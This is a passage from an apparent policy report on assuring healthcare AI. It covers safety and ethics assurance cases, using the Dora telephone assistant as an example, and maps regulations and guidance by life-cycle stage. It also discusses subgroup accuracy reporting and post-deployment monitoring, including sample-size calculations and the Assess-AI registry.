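AMLAS covers the model, so a team needs other methods to argue that the whole clinical service is safe. It is also mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, not for large language models. Other researchers have sketched safety cases for language models, and *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists several among its selected studies, along with one for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis.

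### Two manufacturers and the SAFR project

AMLAS was not designed specifically for healthcare. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues consulted two manufacturers to find out whether it would suit the field (*Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, 2022). One had software that acts as a second reader of mammograms. The other predicted which patients were most likely to need unplanned care, so that its staff could coach them. Each company attended three one-hour online workshops and answered questions about every stage of AMLAS.

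Much of the method fitted the two companies' practice. Both accepted that safety depends on the whole clinical pathway, and both already kept some data back for testing. The fifth stage fitted most closely, although one company warned that extra data for independent verification might be hard to obtain.

The main difference from AMLAS was that both companies judged safety largely by accuracy. AMLAS requires developers to start from harms to patients and work down to targets for the model. Neither company had done this, and neither had set safety requirements for its data. One company also warned that engineers might see safety as extra work that took them away from their main job.

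The companies and researchers also found gaps in AMLAS itself:

- It had too little on monitoring and changing a model after deployment.
- It did not give the hospital an explicit role in deployment.
- It did not specify where clinicians should contribute.
- It had no explicit requirement to test for bias against particular groups of patients.

Laher and colleagues concluded that AMLAS was suitable for healthcare if it came with extra guidance. This is modest evidence, because only two companies took part and some of their employees co-wrote the paper. The companies also gave only their opinion of the method, which is easier than using it to build a complete safety case.

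The review was part of SAFR, the Safety Assurance Framework for Machine Learning in the Healthcare Domain. The University of York lists NHS Digital, BSI and Human Factors Everywhere among those involved. The partners asked what published research could support AMLAS in healthcare, whether healthcare needed its own version, and whether manufacturers could use the method on real products and still meet their regulatory duties. According to the University of York, the early literature review found little published work that supported effective assurance of healthcare AI. The partners decided that a supplement to AMLAS would be enough.

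NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* fills most of the gaps. It lists the points at which clinicians should contribute, such as describing the clinical pathway and checking the data. Manufacturers should set a requirement for coping with data drift, consider bias throughout, and agree with the hospital who will monitor the model and manage changes to it. A manufacturer that claims it can monitor the model without the hospital's help should have clear evidence.

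However, NHS Digital wrote the supplement for the 2021 version of AMLAS. It tells manufacturers to deal with changes to the model under goal G6.8, which the 2025 version does not include. The reference is easy to fix, but it shows how quickly such guidance can go out of date.

### Arguing that a use is ethical

People can have good reasons to object to a safe system. The principles-based ethics assurance argument uses the structure of a safety case to support the broader claim that using a particular system in its intended setting is ethically acceptable. "Acceptable" means that nobody affected could reasonably object, and an objection made merely to gain an advantage is not reasonable. The idea draws on the philosophers T. M. Scanlon and John Rawls.

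Kaas and colleagues describe how a team would build the argument from four principles:

1. **Benefit.** The team records what each affected group stands to gain.
2. **Avoidance of harm.** It records the risks to each group and how well the developer and users have controlled them.
3. **Autonomy.** It considers whether the system manipulates or misleads the people most directly exposed to it, and whether they can give informed consent and intervene.
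4. **Justice.** It compares the three sets of results and decides whether the distribution is fair. For example, no group should bear only risks.

If the distribution of benefits and burdens is unfair, the team proposes changes and reconsiders the result until nobody wants further changes. A large saving for a hospital therefore cannot by itself justify an unfair burden on its staff. Transparency supports all four principles because it requires the team to disclose its assumptions and evidence.

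### Four workshops on Dora

The first real product to go through this process was Dora, an automated telephone assistant from the British company Ufonia. Dora phones patients, most often after cataract surgery, asks about their symptoms and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. In 2023 it had contracts with 12 NHS trusts. Kaas and colleagues held four workshops, with these among the interim results:

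| Principle | Patients | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Convenient calls and no travel costs | More time for work that needs their skills |
| Avoidance of harm | Possible missed complications, or bias in how the software understands speech | Possible burnout if only difficult cases remain |
| Autonomy | Can end the call, but may change how they speak to suit the software | Have little say in whether the hospital uses Dora, and little chance to intervene once calls begin |
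| Justice | People who speak little English may get worse care | May take the blame for a system they did not choose |

The team had not expected the risk to clinicians' autonomy to be so important. Ufonia had already analysed how failures could harm patients, but there was much less evidence about the effects on staff. Dora can call 80 patients at once, which is more than any clinician can supervise, so giving clinicians more control would make it less efficient. Kaas and colleagues warned that a clinician could become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they have little control over. They suggested that hospitals clarify who is responsible and that patients be able to choose a human caller.

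This is the best evidence in the study that the method is useful, since a test of Dora's accuracy would not have revealed the problem. But three of the six authors worked for Ufonia and the other three were at York, where the framework originated. Patients' representatives and a wider group of frontline clinicians had yet to take part, though the team planned to involve them later. Most of the people who might object had therefore not been consulted, which makes it hard to establish that nobody could reasonably object. The team also had no agreed way to weigh a benefit to patients' health against a loss of clinicians' autonomy.

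Kaas and colleagues reported that Dora had 94% sensitivity and 86% specificity when judged against an ophthalmologist who did not know Dora's decision. If 30 of every 100 patients needed further care, Dora would miss about two of them and refer about ten of the other 70 unnecessarily. In a separate review of 1,015 calls, 742 patients completed the call. Of these, 445 no longer needed an appointment, which is 60% of completed calls and 44% of all the patients Dora tried to reach.

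At the time, Dora was a self-declared Class 1 device, even though it carries out clinical conversations without a clinician on the line.

### Dora since 2023

A published study with 225 participants from two UK teaching hospitals, *Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant*, now supports the accuracy figures. *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care*, a review, finds that telephone follow-up has the strongest clinical evidence of any area of AI monitoring after cataract surgery, but concludes that the results do not justify replacing ordinary follow-up visits everywhere.

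*Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation* reports that a Dutch version of Dora had 100% sensitivity one week after surgery, compared with an ordinary telephone consultation. But at four weeks, face-to-face examinations found problems in four patients who had no symptoms. Dora and the clinician who reviewed the calls had missed all four. An assurance case for Dora should therefore state the assumption that patients with a problem will have symptoms to report, because a more accurate model would not help if that assumption were false.

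Dora's technology has also changed since 2023, when it used custom software to classify what patients said. AI Engineer, a conference website, reports that Dora now combines large language models with fixed controls and that Ufonia tests it with simulated patients. Any argument that relies on the 2023 workshops or the original accuracy study therefore needs fresh evidence for the new design.

Use has since grown. In April 2026 Ufonia reported more than 165,000 patient interactions across over 22 NHS organisations. The same month, Higham, Sideri and colleagues published *Evaluation of Routine Clinical Deployment of an Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Assistant* (2026), a study of Dora's routine use in the NHS. Ufonia's founder was a co-author, so independent confirmation would be valuable. Ufonia's *Autonomous telemedicine*, a listing for public sector buyers, describes Dora as a registered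 device with a UKCA mark (the British conformity mark), but the mark alone does not show the device's current class.

Some later work is relevant to problems raised in the workshops. Moorfields Eye Hospital's *AI Trial Expands Patient Access with Multilingual Clinical Consultations* (2025) describes a publicly funded trial of Dora in other languages, which Ufonia hopes will lead to regulatory approval for multilingual use. This could help patients who speak little English, but it would not change clinicians' position.

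### Arguments written to persuade

People who set out to show that a product is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the British Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

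The X-ray company could make the same mistake by supporting the claim "the tool is accurate enough" with the tool's overall sensitivity of 90% and never mentioning patients with scarred lungs. The argument would look complete because every box in the diagram would have evidence under it. Templates can make this worse. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous, though they expect well-documented templates to reduce the risk.

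A company can be selective in a checklist as well as in an assurance case, which is a reason to give the argument to an independent reviewer with enough time and clinical knowledge to look for missing claims as well as weak ones. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) favours outside assessors because they are less likely to have a conflict of interest.

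The lack of evidence is harder to address. Kim and colleagues found that most approaches to evaluating AI lack empirical evidence that they are usable and effective. Paterson and colleagues are still evaluating AMLAS through case studies, which can show that a team built a safety case and found problems while doing so. But a case study has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the team would have found the same problems with a good checklist.

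Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by planting ten known faults in one product's file and randomly assigning reviewers to receive it as either a checklist or an argument. Some of the faults should be omissions, such as an untested group of patients, because omissions are the easiest to overlook in a tidy diagram.

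## Which life-cycle stages each document covers

The table shows which of the seven stages used by Kaas and colleagues each main document covers, and where the guidance as a whole has gaps. A filled circle (●) means that a law or a mandatory national standard requires someone to act at that stage. An open circle (○) means that the document recommends action or sets voluntary criteria. A dash (–) means that the document does not cover the stage, apart perhaps from a reminder to obey the law. A document gets a circle for widespread use only if it calls for someone to act again when the product reaches another hospital.

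| Document | Early research | Model development | Evaluation | Clearance | Deployment | Widespread use | Continuing evaluation | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device law | – | ● | ● | ● | – | – | ● | Manufacturer; hospital for some incident reports |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | – | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | – | ○ | Manufacturer |
| FDA guidance on change control plans | – | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ | – | ○ | Manufacturer |
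| EU Medical Device Regulation | – | ● | ● | ● | – | – | ● | Manufacturer |
| EU AI Act (for devices, from August 2028) | – | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | ● | Manufacturer; hospital from deployment |
| UK Medical Devices Regulations | – | ● | ● | ● | – | – | ● | Manufacturer |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 (England) | – | ● | ● | – | ● | ● | ● | Manufacturer; hospital from deployment |
| NICE evidence standards framework | – | ○ | ○ | – | ○ | – | ○ | Manufacturer |
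| ISO 13485, ISO 14971 and IEC 62304 | – | ○ | ○ | – | – | – | ○ | Manufacturer |
| BS 30440 | ○ | ○ | ○ | – | ○ | – | ○ | Manufacturer |
| TRIPOD+AI | – | ○ | ○ | – | – | – | – | Researchers |
| STARD-AI, SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI | – | – | ○ | – | – | – | – | Researchers |
| DECIDE-AI | – | – | ○ | – | – | – | – | Researchers |
| FUTURE-AI | ○ | ○ | ○ | – | ○ | ○ | ○ | Developers |
| AMLAS with the NHS supplement | – | ○ | ○ | – | ○ | – | ○ | Manufacturer, with the hospital |
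| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | – | – | – | – | ○ | ○ | ○ | Hospital |

Evaluation is the best-covered stage, with a circle in 15 of the 16 rows. Continuing evaluation has 13. A circle shows only that a document deals with the stage, so this count is consistent with the complaint by Kaas and colleagues that guidance was weakest after deployment. They were complaining about a lack of practical help.

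Early research and widespread use have the fewest circles. The gap in early research can matter even though no patient depends on the software yet, because a developer can choose the wrong problem at that stage, such as a reading queue that accounts for little of the wait for a diagnosis.

Most of the filled circles apply to manufacturers, and hospitals have fewer duties. US law requires hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and DCB0160 requires English hospitals to assess the risks of their own installation. The AI Act is due to add duties for hospitals in the EU from August 2028. *Global AI Governance in Healthcare* (2024) analysed 25 laws and guidance documents from 14 jurisdictions and found that governments have mostly fitted AI into existing device law. This partly explains the imbalance, because device law mainly addresses the company that sells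 the product.

### Cells open to dispute

Some cells depend on how we distinguish requirements from advice. BS 30440 has open circles because no law requires it, but a company must meet its criteria to be certified. US quality rules now incorporate ISO 13485, so an American manufacturer could reasonably fill in the circles in that row. The distinction is clearer in Europe. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) notes that the MDR is binding, while the coordination group's guidance on it is not.

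The filled circle for US device law under continuing evaluation is a generous rating. It mainly reflects incident reporting, since the FDA generally doesn't require manufacturers to keep measuring the accuracy of devices cleared through the 510(k) route. If the column covered only measured performance, the entry for most AI devices would be a dash.

The Joint Commission guidance tells hospitals to ask vendors how they validated a product and checked it for bias, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*. It has a dash under evaluation because hospitals that ask for test results aren't running the tests themselves. Vendors will still need an answer if enough hospitals ask.

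Sources differ on which stage DECIDE-AI covers. This report lists it under evaluation because it covers small studies in live care. Kuziemsky, Chrimes and colleagues (2024), in *AI Quality Standards in Health Care*, put it one phase earlier, as preparation for a clinical study. Saini and colleagues match it to two of their five stages, which run from work on stored data to live pilots.

The circles also don't show how detailed each document's coverage is. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, rates coverage as full only if a document sets an explicit operational requirement, and as partial if it gives a relevant principle without implementation detail. Many of the circles here, including some filled ones, would be partial on that scale. For example, the AI Act requires representative data but leaves the manufacturer to work out how many hospitals the data must come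 from.

A circle also does not show that the advice is well founded. *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology* appraised 16 guidance documents and recommended only four without reservation. Their median score for clarity was 86%, but none of the 16 scored above 54% for rigour of development.

### What earlier reviews found

Researchers have mapped the field several times and disagree about where the guidance runs out.

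*Guidelines and quality criteria for artificial intelligence-based prediction models in healthcare* (de Hond, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2022) reviews 72 documents with practical advice on prediction models, found by searching three databases, following up reference lists and consulting 14 experts. The documents contain plenty of advice on preparing data and on developing and validating models, but much less on building the software, measuring its effect on care and putting it into practice.

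Part of that gap comes from how De Hond and colleagues searched. They excluded guidance for whole institutions and documents limited to legal or governance frameworks, which are among the most likely to cover deployment. Their search also ended in January 2021, before most of the documents in the table existed.

Kuziemsky and colleagues instead asked whether researchers use the standards. Their umbrella review (a review of other reviews) covered 33 reviews of healthcare AI published from 2020 to 2022. Of these, 13 had applied a quality standard, mostly to judge the methods or reporting of the studies. The team also checked 178 of the original studies, or one in ten. Only 25 mentioned using a standard or needing one, so the share that used one may be lower than the 14% given in the paper's abstract.

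The figure is low partly because CONSORT-AI dates only from 2020 and TRIPOD+AI from 2024. Most of the studies also stopped before clinical testing, so standards for trials or deployment had little relevance to them.

*Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* (Atmaca, Ul Islam and colleagues, 2026) compares 76 standards and guidance documents with the requirements of the EU Medical Device Regulation (MDR). It lists 18 gaps, ranging from data quality to monitoring for drift. It names relevant standards for each gap, but usually describes them as not specific to medicine or not tied to the MDR.

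Under that demanding test, the early stages appear to have much less coverage than de Hond and colleagues found. The test also measures everything against the MDR, so the MDR's lack of rules on data quality still counts as a gap, although the AI Act contains some. Atmaca and colleagues list BS 30440 against seven of the 18 gaps, including external validation and clinical evaluation, but not against drift, although monitoring is one of the standard's five phases.

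The most recent review found the most coverage of the later stages. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues, 2026) covers 19 governance frameworks, found in a search up to March 2026. Of these, 16 covered maintenance and monitoring, but only nine covered integrating AI into the health system. The high count for monitoring is unsurprising because the review included only self-described AI governance documents.

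Alami and colleagues also rated the quality of the 19 frameworks on a seven-point scale. Seventeen scored three or less for implementability, which includes the resources needed and the likely obstacles. Guidance now covers more post-deployment topics, but a hospital would still find few instructions it could carry out.

### How the choice of stages changes the gaps

Each of these reviews divides a product's life differently, and so do other bodies. The FDA's digital health centre uses seven steps (Citeline, *DHCoE AI Lifecycle Management Plan To Serve As ‘Playbook’ For Standards*), and CHAI uses six (HealthExec, *Coalition for Health AI publishes stakeholder guide, proposes 6-stage AI lifecycle*). The National Academy of Medicine's *An Artificial Intelligence Code of Conduct for Health and Medicine* (2025) compared several schemes before settling on five stages. The table shows roughly how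 four of these schemes fit the seven stages.

| Stage | De Hond and colleagues | Kuziemsky and colleagues | Atmaca and colleagues | National Academy of Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Data preparation | Preparation | Early-stage considerations | Design |
| Model development | Data preparation, model development and software development | Model development | Design and development | Data management and development |
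| Evaluation | Validation and impact assessment | Performance assessment and clinical testing | Design and development | Development |
| Clearance | No stage | Implementation | Regulatory submission | No stage |
| Deployment | Implementation | Implementation | No stage | Implementation |
| Widespread use | Implementation | Implementation | No stage | Implementation |
| Continuing evaluation | Implementation | Implementation | Post-market surveillance | Maintenance, including decommissioning |

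Documents on very different subjects can fill a broad stage. Kuziemsky and colleagues put legal approval, installation and governance into one implementation phase, so a paper about FDA approvals counts towards the same phase as a plan for monitoring. A scheme also can't show a gap at a stage it leaves out. Atmaca and colleagues follow the manufacturer's path through device law, which has no separate point at which a hospital installs the product, so their scheme can't show that the MDR requires little of hospitals.

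The National Academy of Medicine's life cycle has no clearance stage, but it includes decommissioning, which means removing a system that no longer works well or that nobody needs. If the X-ray tool's maker stopped supporting it, the hospital would have to restore the old reading order and keep the records needed to investigate any missed cancers. The seven stages don't include decommissioning, so the large table would not show whether any document explains how to do this.

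### Accuracy by subgroup in five documents

Suppose the X-ray company tests its tool on images of 1,000 lung cancers from several hospitals, and the tool flags 900. It flags 352 of the 400 cancers in women (88%) and 548 of the 600 in men (91%). Only 50 of the cancers are in Black patients. The tool flags 42 of these (84%), but the true figure could plausibly be between 71% and 92%.

Five of the documents discuss such results. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), published in the medical journal JAMA, summarizes the Joint Commission guidance and lists what hospitals should do about bias, from requesting the vendor's data to running regular audits.

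| Document | What it asks for | What remains after the company's test |
|---|---|---|
| FDA draft | Results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, site and equipment | Tests on US patients, if most of the images came from elsewhere |
| AI Act | Accuracy for particular groups, where appropriate, and a search for bias in the data | Evidence that the data suit the places in Europe where hospitals will use the tool |
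| BS 30440 | Evidence of fair outcomes | An auditor's judgment on the differences between groups |
| TRIPOD+AI | Accuracy in key subgroups, with confidence intervals | A published account of the methods and results |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | The vendor's bias data, a test on local data and regular bias audits | The local test and the audits |

One well-planned analysis can supply most of this. The company can use the same results in its FDA submission, its European technical file, its evidence for the auditor and a journal article, and can give hospitals a short version as a model card. American and British health services use different ethnic categories, so the company should keep each patient's result as well as the totals. It can then regroup the patients without rerunning the test.

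It is harder to use the same images for the US and the EU, because the FDA wants evidence that applies to US patients, while the AI Act requires data that reflect the setting where people will use the system. A company that plans for both markets from the start can collect images from both and analyse them together. A company that tests only in England will probably have to pay for a second study.

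No manufacturer can do the local test in advance, and a single hospital may have too few patients to do it alone. If family doctors send a hospital 10,000 patients for X-rays each year and 5% of them are Black, the hospital will see about three lung cancers a year in this group. The hospital would have to pool its results with other hospitals to find out whether the tool misses too many of these cancers.

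The FDA draft, the AI Act and TRIPOD+AI set no general minimum number of patients for each group, so a test with 50 cancers in a group could satisfy all three. The company could meet every reporting requirement and still not know whether its tool works worse for Black patients.

### Differences in wording and in substance

Some documents describe the same duty in different words. The MDR's "manufacturer" is the AI Act's "provider". American labelling corresponds largely to European instructions for use, and engineers use "drift monitoring" for part of what the National Academy of Medicine calls "algorithmovigilance". These differences waste time, but a company that recognises them does not need new evidence.

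A word with several meanings is more dangerous. In American health policy, "provider" usually means a hospital or a clinician. If a contract says the provider will monitor the X-ray tool, the company and the hospital could each think the other has agreed to do it.

"Validation" is the most confusing term because it means different things in different documents. If a company advertises that it validated its tool on 5,000 X-rays, a machine learning engineer may think it used those images to tune the model. The AI Act's definition of "validation data" is close to that and includes data for tuning. The FDA would expect evidence about the finished device. The Joint Commission uses "local validation" for a test on the hospital's own patients, and the College of American Pathologists uses "validation" for a test in live clinical use.

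A hospital that misunderstands "validation" could rely on a sensitivity figure from the same images the company used to choose its threshold. TRIPOD+AI (Collins and colleagues) avoids the problem by using "evaluation" instead. That works within one guideline, but regulators and engineers are unlikely to give up a word already in their laws, standards and software. A buyer can protect itself by asking which images the company used, whether they had influenced the model or its threshold, and who ran the test.

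Two documents conflict when doing what one permits or requires makes it harder to comply with the other. The clearest conflicts are over updates. Suppose the company retrains its tool to find more cancers in scarred lungs. Under an authorised change control plan, it can release the new version in the United States at once, but in Europe it may have to wait for its notified body to approve it. During that wait, hospitals in the two regions use different versions, and results from American hospitals no longer apply directly to European ones.

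Trials can conflict with risk management in a similar way. Saini and colleagues want the main comparative trial to test a locked version of the software. If the company discovered the weakness in scarred lungs halfway through, it would have a safety reason to change the software, even though there would be a scientific reason to leave it alone. The investigators can reduce this problem, but not remove it, by agreeing in advance what would justify a change.

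Privacy law can also conflict with the need to keep records. De Hond and colleagues advise developers to plan for patients who withdraw consent or ask for their data to be deleted. An auditor needs the original test images to reproduce the 90% figure, and each deletion makes the figure harder to reproduce.

### A map or a single framework

Saini and colleagues favour connecting the existing documents. They describe their proposal, IDEAL-AI, as an "orchestration layer" and compare it with nine existing frameworks and resources. It organises the evidence needed at each stage and leaves legal compliance to the laws and standards that already cover it. This approach allows for the documents' different purposes, since a reporting checklist, for example, can't authorise a product.

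A good map of the documents would also spare companies from working out for themselves that one subgroup analysis can serve five purposes. CHAI's *Assurance Standards Guide* (2024) includes practices that the FDA and other agencies already cover, but it does not set out the overlaps, which CHAI left for later versions.

Overviews of regulatory guidance go out of date. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Shanmugam, Rajendran and colleagues, 2026) reviews 37 papers and 19 regulatory documents. It describes the FDA's Software Precertification Program as if it were still running, although the FDA ended that pilot in 2022. A company that relied on this account could plan for a regulatory route that no longer exists.

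Shanmugam and colleagues want regulators to harmonise their terms, trial principles and rules for monitoring after sale, and Atmaca and colleagues also call for greater harmonisation. The main argument for harmonising rules, rather than only mapping them, is that a map can't supply a missing provision or resolve a conflict between two laws. If the MDR has no equivalent of a change control plan, for example, recording that gap in a table doesn't help a European hospital that is waiting for an update.

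*From Bench to Bedside* revives a more ambitious proposal from 2020, for regulators to move from a product view to a system view, assessing the product and its setting together. This could eventually include authorisation for a particular hospital, which would account for differences in scanners and patients better than a single approval does. But the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine, and thousands of separate authorisations would be far more work than one.

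The members of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum agreed on ten principles for machine learning only by keeping them very general. A single framework for regulators, hospitals and researchers in every country would probably be just as general, or take so long to negotiate that the technology would have changed by then. It would also add another document to follow in the meantime.

A map is therefore better for duties that differ only in wording, provided a named body keeps it up to date. For "validation" and "provider", a shared glossary would help more than a new framework, and standards bodies could publish one fairly quickly. Resolving the conflict over updates requires a change in European device law. The EU is already revising that law, so adding an equivalent of the change control plan now would be much easier than negotiating a worldwide framework.

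## Who must monitor a system once it is in use

Most of the documents in the large table call for continued evaluation of a product after deployment, but they differ on who should do it. The manufacturer knows how the tool works, the hospital holds the records that show whether it was right, a shared registry can combine results from many hospitals, and a regulator can compel the others to act. Each option has supporters, several of whom would prefer to leave most of the work to others.

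### What the law requires after sale

| Rules | Manufacturer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA, normally within 30 days | Report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within 10 working days |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Follow a surveillance plan, collect clinical data, write periodic safety reports, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or sooner after a death | No EU-wide duty to report, though national law may add one |
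| EU AI Act (for devices, from August 2028) | Collect and analyse performance data throughout the product's life | Monitor the system as the instructions direct, inform the manufacturer, and suspend use if the system may be dangerous |
| Great Britain, since June 2025 | Much the same as under the EU Medical Device Regulation | No new duty, though DCB0160 still applies in England |

In the United States, the duties start when somebody notices an event. AHA points out that the reporting form has categories for malfunction, injury and death but no fields for risks specific to AI, such as a mismatch between the training data and the hospital's patients. The FDA can order surveillance of a particular device, but *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* notes that continuous monitoring is not mandatory in radiology.

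European device law goes further by requiring the manufacturer to look for problems. Clinical follow-up after sale is meant to verify that the device remains safe and keeps performing (Atmaca et al.). For a class IIb device like the X-ray tool, the manufacturer must update its safety report at least once a year. The law's definition of an incident includes a deterioration in performance, so a fall in sensitivity could qualify even if no patient is known to have been harmed. But the law does not specify how often to measure sensitivity, and the manufacturer cannot measure it without diagnoses from hospitals.

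Great Britain's surveillance rules came into force on 16 June 2025 and also cover CE-marked devices sold there. They have the same weakness, because the duties fall on manufacturers. Manufacturers would also be responsible for the regular performance reports that the National Commission wants.

Only the AI Act connects the manufacturer and the hospital, by requiring the hospital to monitor the tool and pass on what it learns. The hospital must follow the instructions for use when monitoring, so a manufacturer could specify in them the data it needs. However, this duty might never apply to users of medical devices if the EU moves devices out of the Act's direct high-risk regime. Elsewhere, hospitals mostly rely on voluntary standards and frameworks like those listed in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study.

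### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

A monitoring team can track the images going into the tool, the results coming out, and the patients' eventual diagnoses. Images and results are available almost at once. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) ran two commercial chest X-ray products on stored images at two NHS trusts. Their dashboard showed each result about 20 seconds after the image arrived.

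The monitoring software checked the AI's inputs by reducing each image to a set of numbers and flagging those that looked unlike the rest. At one trust it flagged 78 of 898 images. Most of the flagged images had a real peculiarity, such as a badly positioned patient, an implant or an artefact. This early warning is useful because radiographers can correct poor positioning before it affects the AI.

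The researchers monitored the products' outputs by keeping a cumulative sum chart for each finding. The chart adds up the differences between how often the product reports the finding and how often it would be expected to, given the patients' age and sex, so a small but persistent shift eventually crosses a limit. They set the limits to detect a doubling or halving of the odds of a positive result. Both products were stable on most findings, and the charts raised four alarms in total. Some of these may be due to chance, since the researchers ran many charts, each with about a 5% risk of a false alarm.

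Output charts can easily miss a fall in sensitivity. At a hospital where 2% of patients have lung cancer, the hypothetical X-ray tool flags 116 of every 1,000 X-rays, 18 correctly and 98 wrongly. If its sensitivity drops to 80% but its specificity does not change, it flags 114. A chart designed to detect a halving of the odds would miss that change. A general drop in scores would be easier to spot because false alarms would fall too.

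Luis and colleagues also tracked how often readers accepted the AI's output over ten sessions. Agreement was steady at one trust. At the other, they estimate with a statistical model that it rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth. The readers may have grown too trusting or learned when the software was right. The researchers say they cannot tell which without confirmed diagnoses.

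The study used stored images and only four readers at each trust, and some of its authors work for Newton's Tree, whose platform it tested. The platform deleted raw monitoring data after 30 days, and the team lost the second trust's image and output data because it did not extract them in time. A hospital investigating a late cancer diagnosis would need those records for much longer.

Confirmed diagnoses are the only direct check on a tool's sensitivity, but they arrive slowly. In LungIMPACT, the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was about six weeks. Cancers that both the tool and the radiologist miss take longer to emerge, and the monitoring team needs those cases most. A patient may return a year later, go to a different hospital or die of something else first. A hospital that counts only diagnoses made within three months will leave out many of the tool's worst errors and overestimate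 its sensitivity.

### When treatment hides an error

For some tools, even a complete set of outcomes can mislead because staff act on the alerts. Suppose a ward tool warns in one month that 100 patients may be about to deteriorate, and 50 of them would do so without treatment. Staff respond quickly and prevent 30 of those deteriorations, so 20 patients deteriorate and 80 stay well. No one can tell from the records which of the alerts for those 80 patients were false alarms and which led staff to prevent a deterioration.

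Now suppose the tool gets worse, and only 25 of the next 100 patients it flags would deteriorate without treatment. Staff, who have started to distrust the alerts, respond more slowly and prevent only five of these cases. The outcome figures are the same as before, with 20 patients deteriorating and 80 staying well, even though the share of correct alerts has halved.

Recording what staff did after each alert, and when, would help. Withholding a random sample of alerts would give a clearer answer, but a hospital could justify that only if it was unsure whether the alerts helped patients.

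The X-ray tool has less of this problem because a flag does not change whether the patient has cancer. But a flag may prompt a radiologist to recommend a CT scan that confirms a small cancer, while a similar cancer that the tool did not flag goes undiscovered. Monitoring then counts the first as a correct detection but does not count the second as a miss.

### How long one hospital would have to wait

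Suppose a hospital has the diagnoses and wants to know whether sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The test is one-sided because the hospital is looking only for a decline. The usual approximate formula for the number of confirmed cancers is:

n = [1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)]² ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 69

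The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. An exact calculation requires several more cases. Finding 69 cancers would take about 3,450 X-rays at 2% prevalence and 11,500 at the 0.6% found among patients referred by English family doctors.

| Who is monitoring | X-rays a year | Prevalence | Cancers a year | Time to reach 69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
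| One small hospital | 2,000 | 2% | 40 | 21 months |
| One small hospital | 2,000 | 0.6% | 12 | Nearly 6 years |
| One larger hospital | 10,000 | 0.6% | 60 | 14 months |
| Twenty small hospitals together | 40,000 | 0.6% | 240 | 3 to 4 months |

These times do not include the wait for diagnoses. The small hospital could therefore need about two years even at the higher prevalence, and the manufacturer may have replaced the version under test by then. Detecting a smaller fall, from 90% to 85%, would require about 250 cancers. Repeating the test every month would also require a stricter standard each time, as in an adaptive trial.

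If the law required every hospital to measure sensitivity, small ones could comply in full and learn almost nothing. Large organisations can do more. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring at the Mayo Clinic, which has put 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice and has a dedicated team to look after them.

Pooling solves the shortage of cases only for faults that the hospitals share, such as a bad update. If a new scanner reduces sensitivity to 80% at one of the twenty small hospitals, the network's overall figure falls only from 90% to 89.5%. That hospital has to rely on quicker, cruder signals. Its staff know the scanner is new and can check the images and the number of flags the same day.

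### Assess-AI

The American College of Radiology launched its registry, Assess-AI, in November 2024 to pool results in this way. American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs* explains how it works:

1. Software at the imaging facility gathers the AI result, details of the scan, the patient's demographics and the radiologist's report.
2. The facility removes identifying information, apart from the date of the scan.
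3. A large language model reads the report and answers a fixed question, such as whether the radiologist reported bleeding in the brain.
4. The registry compares that answer with the AI result, and compares the facility's rate of agreement with national figures and with similar facilities.

Staff can then look up the disagreements on their own system. The College calls the language model's answer "surrogate ground truth", because no radiologist has checked it and the model can misread a report. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) describes a similar method, in which several language models together read reports to check a triage tool for brain bleeds.

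Checking a tool against radiologists' reports is much faster than waiting for diagnoses, because reports arrive within hours or days. But even a perfectly read report gives only the radiologist's opinion. Suppose that a tool flags 80 of 100 lung cancers, and that radiologists report 76 of those 80 but only 10 of the 20 the tool missed. The registry then records 86 cancers, 76 of them flagged, and calculates a sensitivity of 88% instead of 80%. If radiologists rely more on the tool over time, they will miss more of the cancers it misses, and the tool will appear to improve. The American College of Radiology (2025) says in its reply to the FDA that it plans an optional link to hospitals' health records, which would help to correct this error.

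Small practices can afford the registry, which charges $1,500 to $12,500 depending on size, plus $500 to register. The American College of Radiology (2026) lists 12 supported uses, including brain bleeds and collapsed lungs. Lung cancer on chest X-rays is not listed, so the makers and users of the X-ray tool would have to wait for the registry to add that use.

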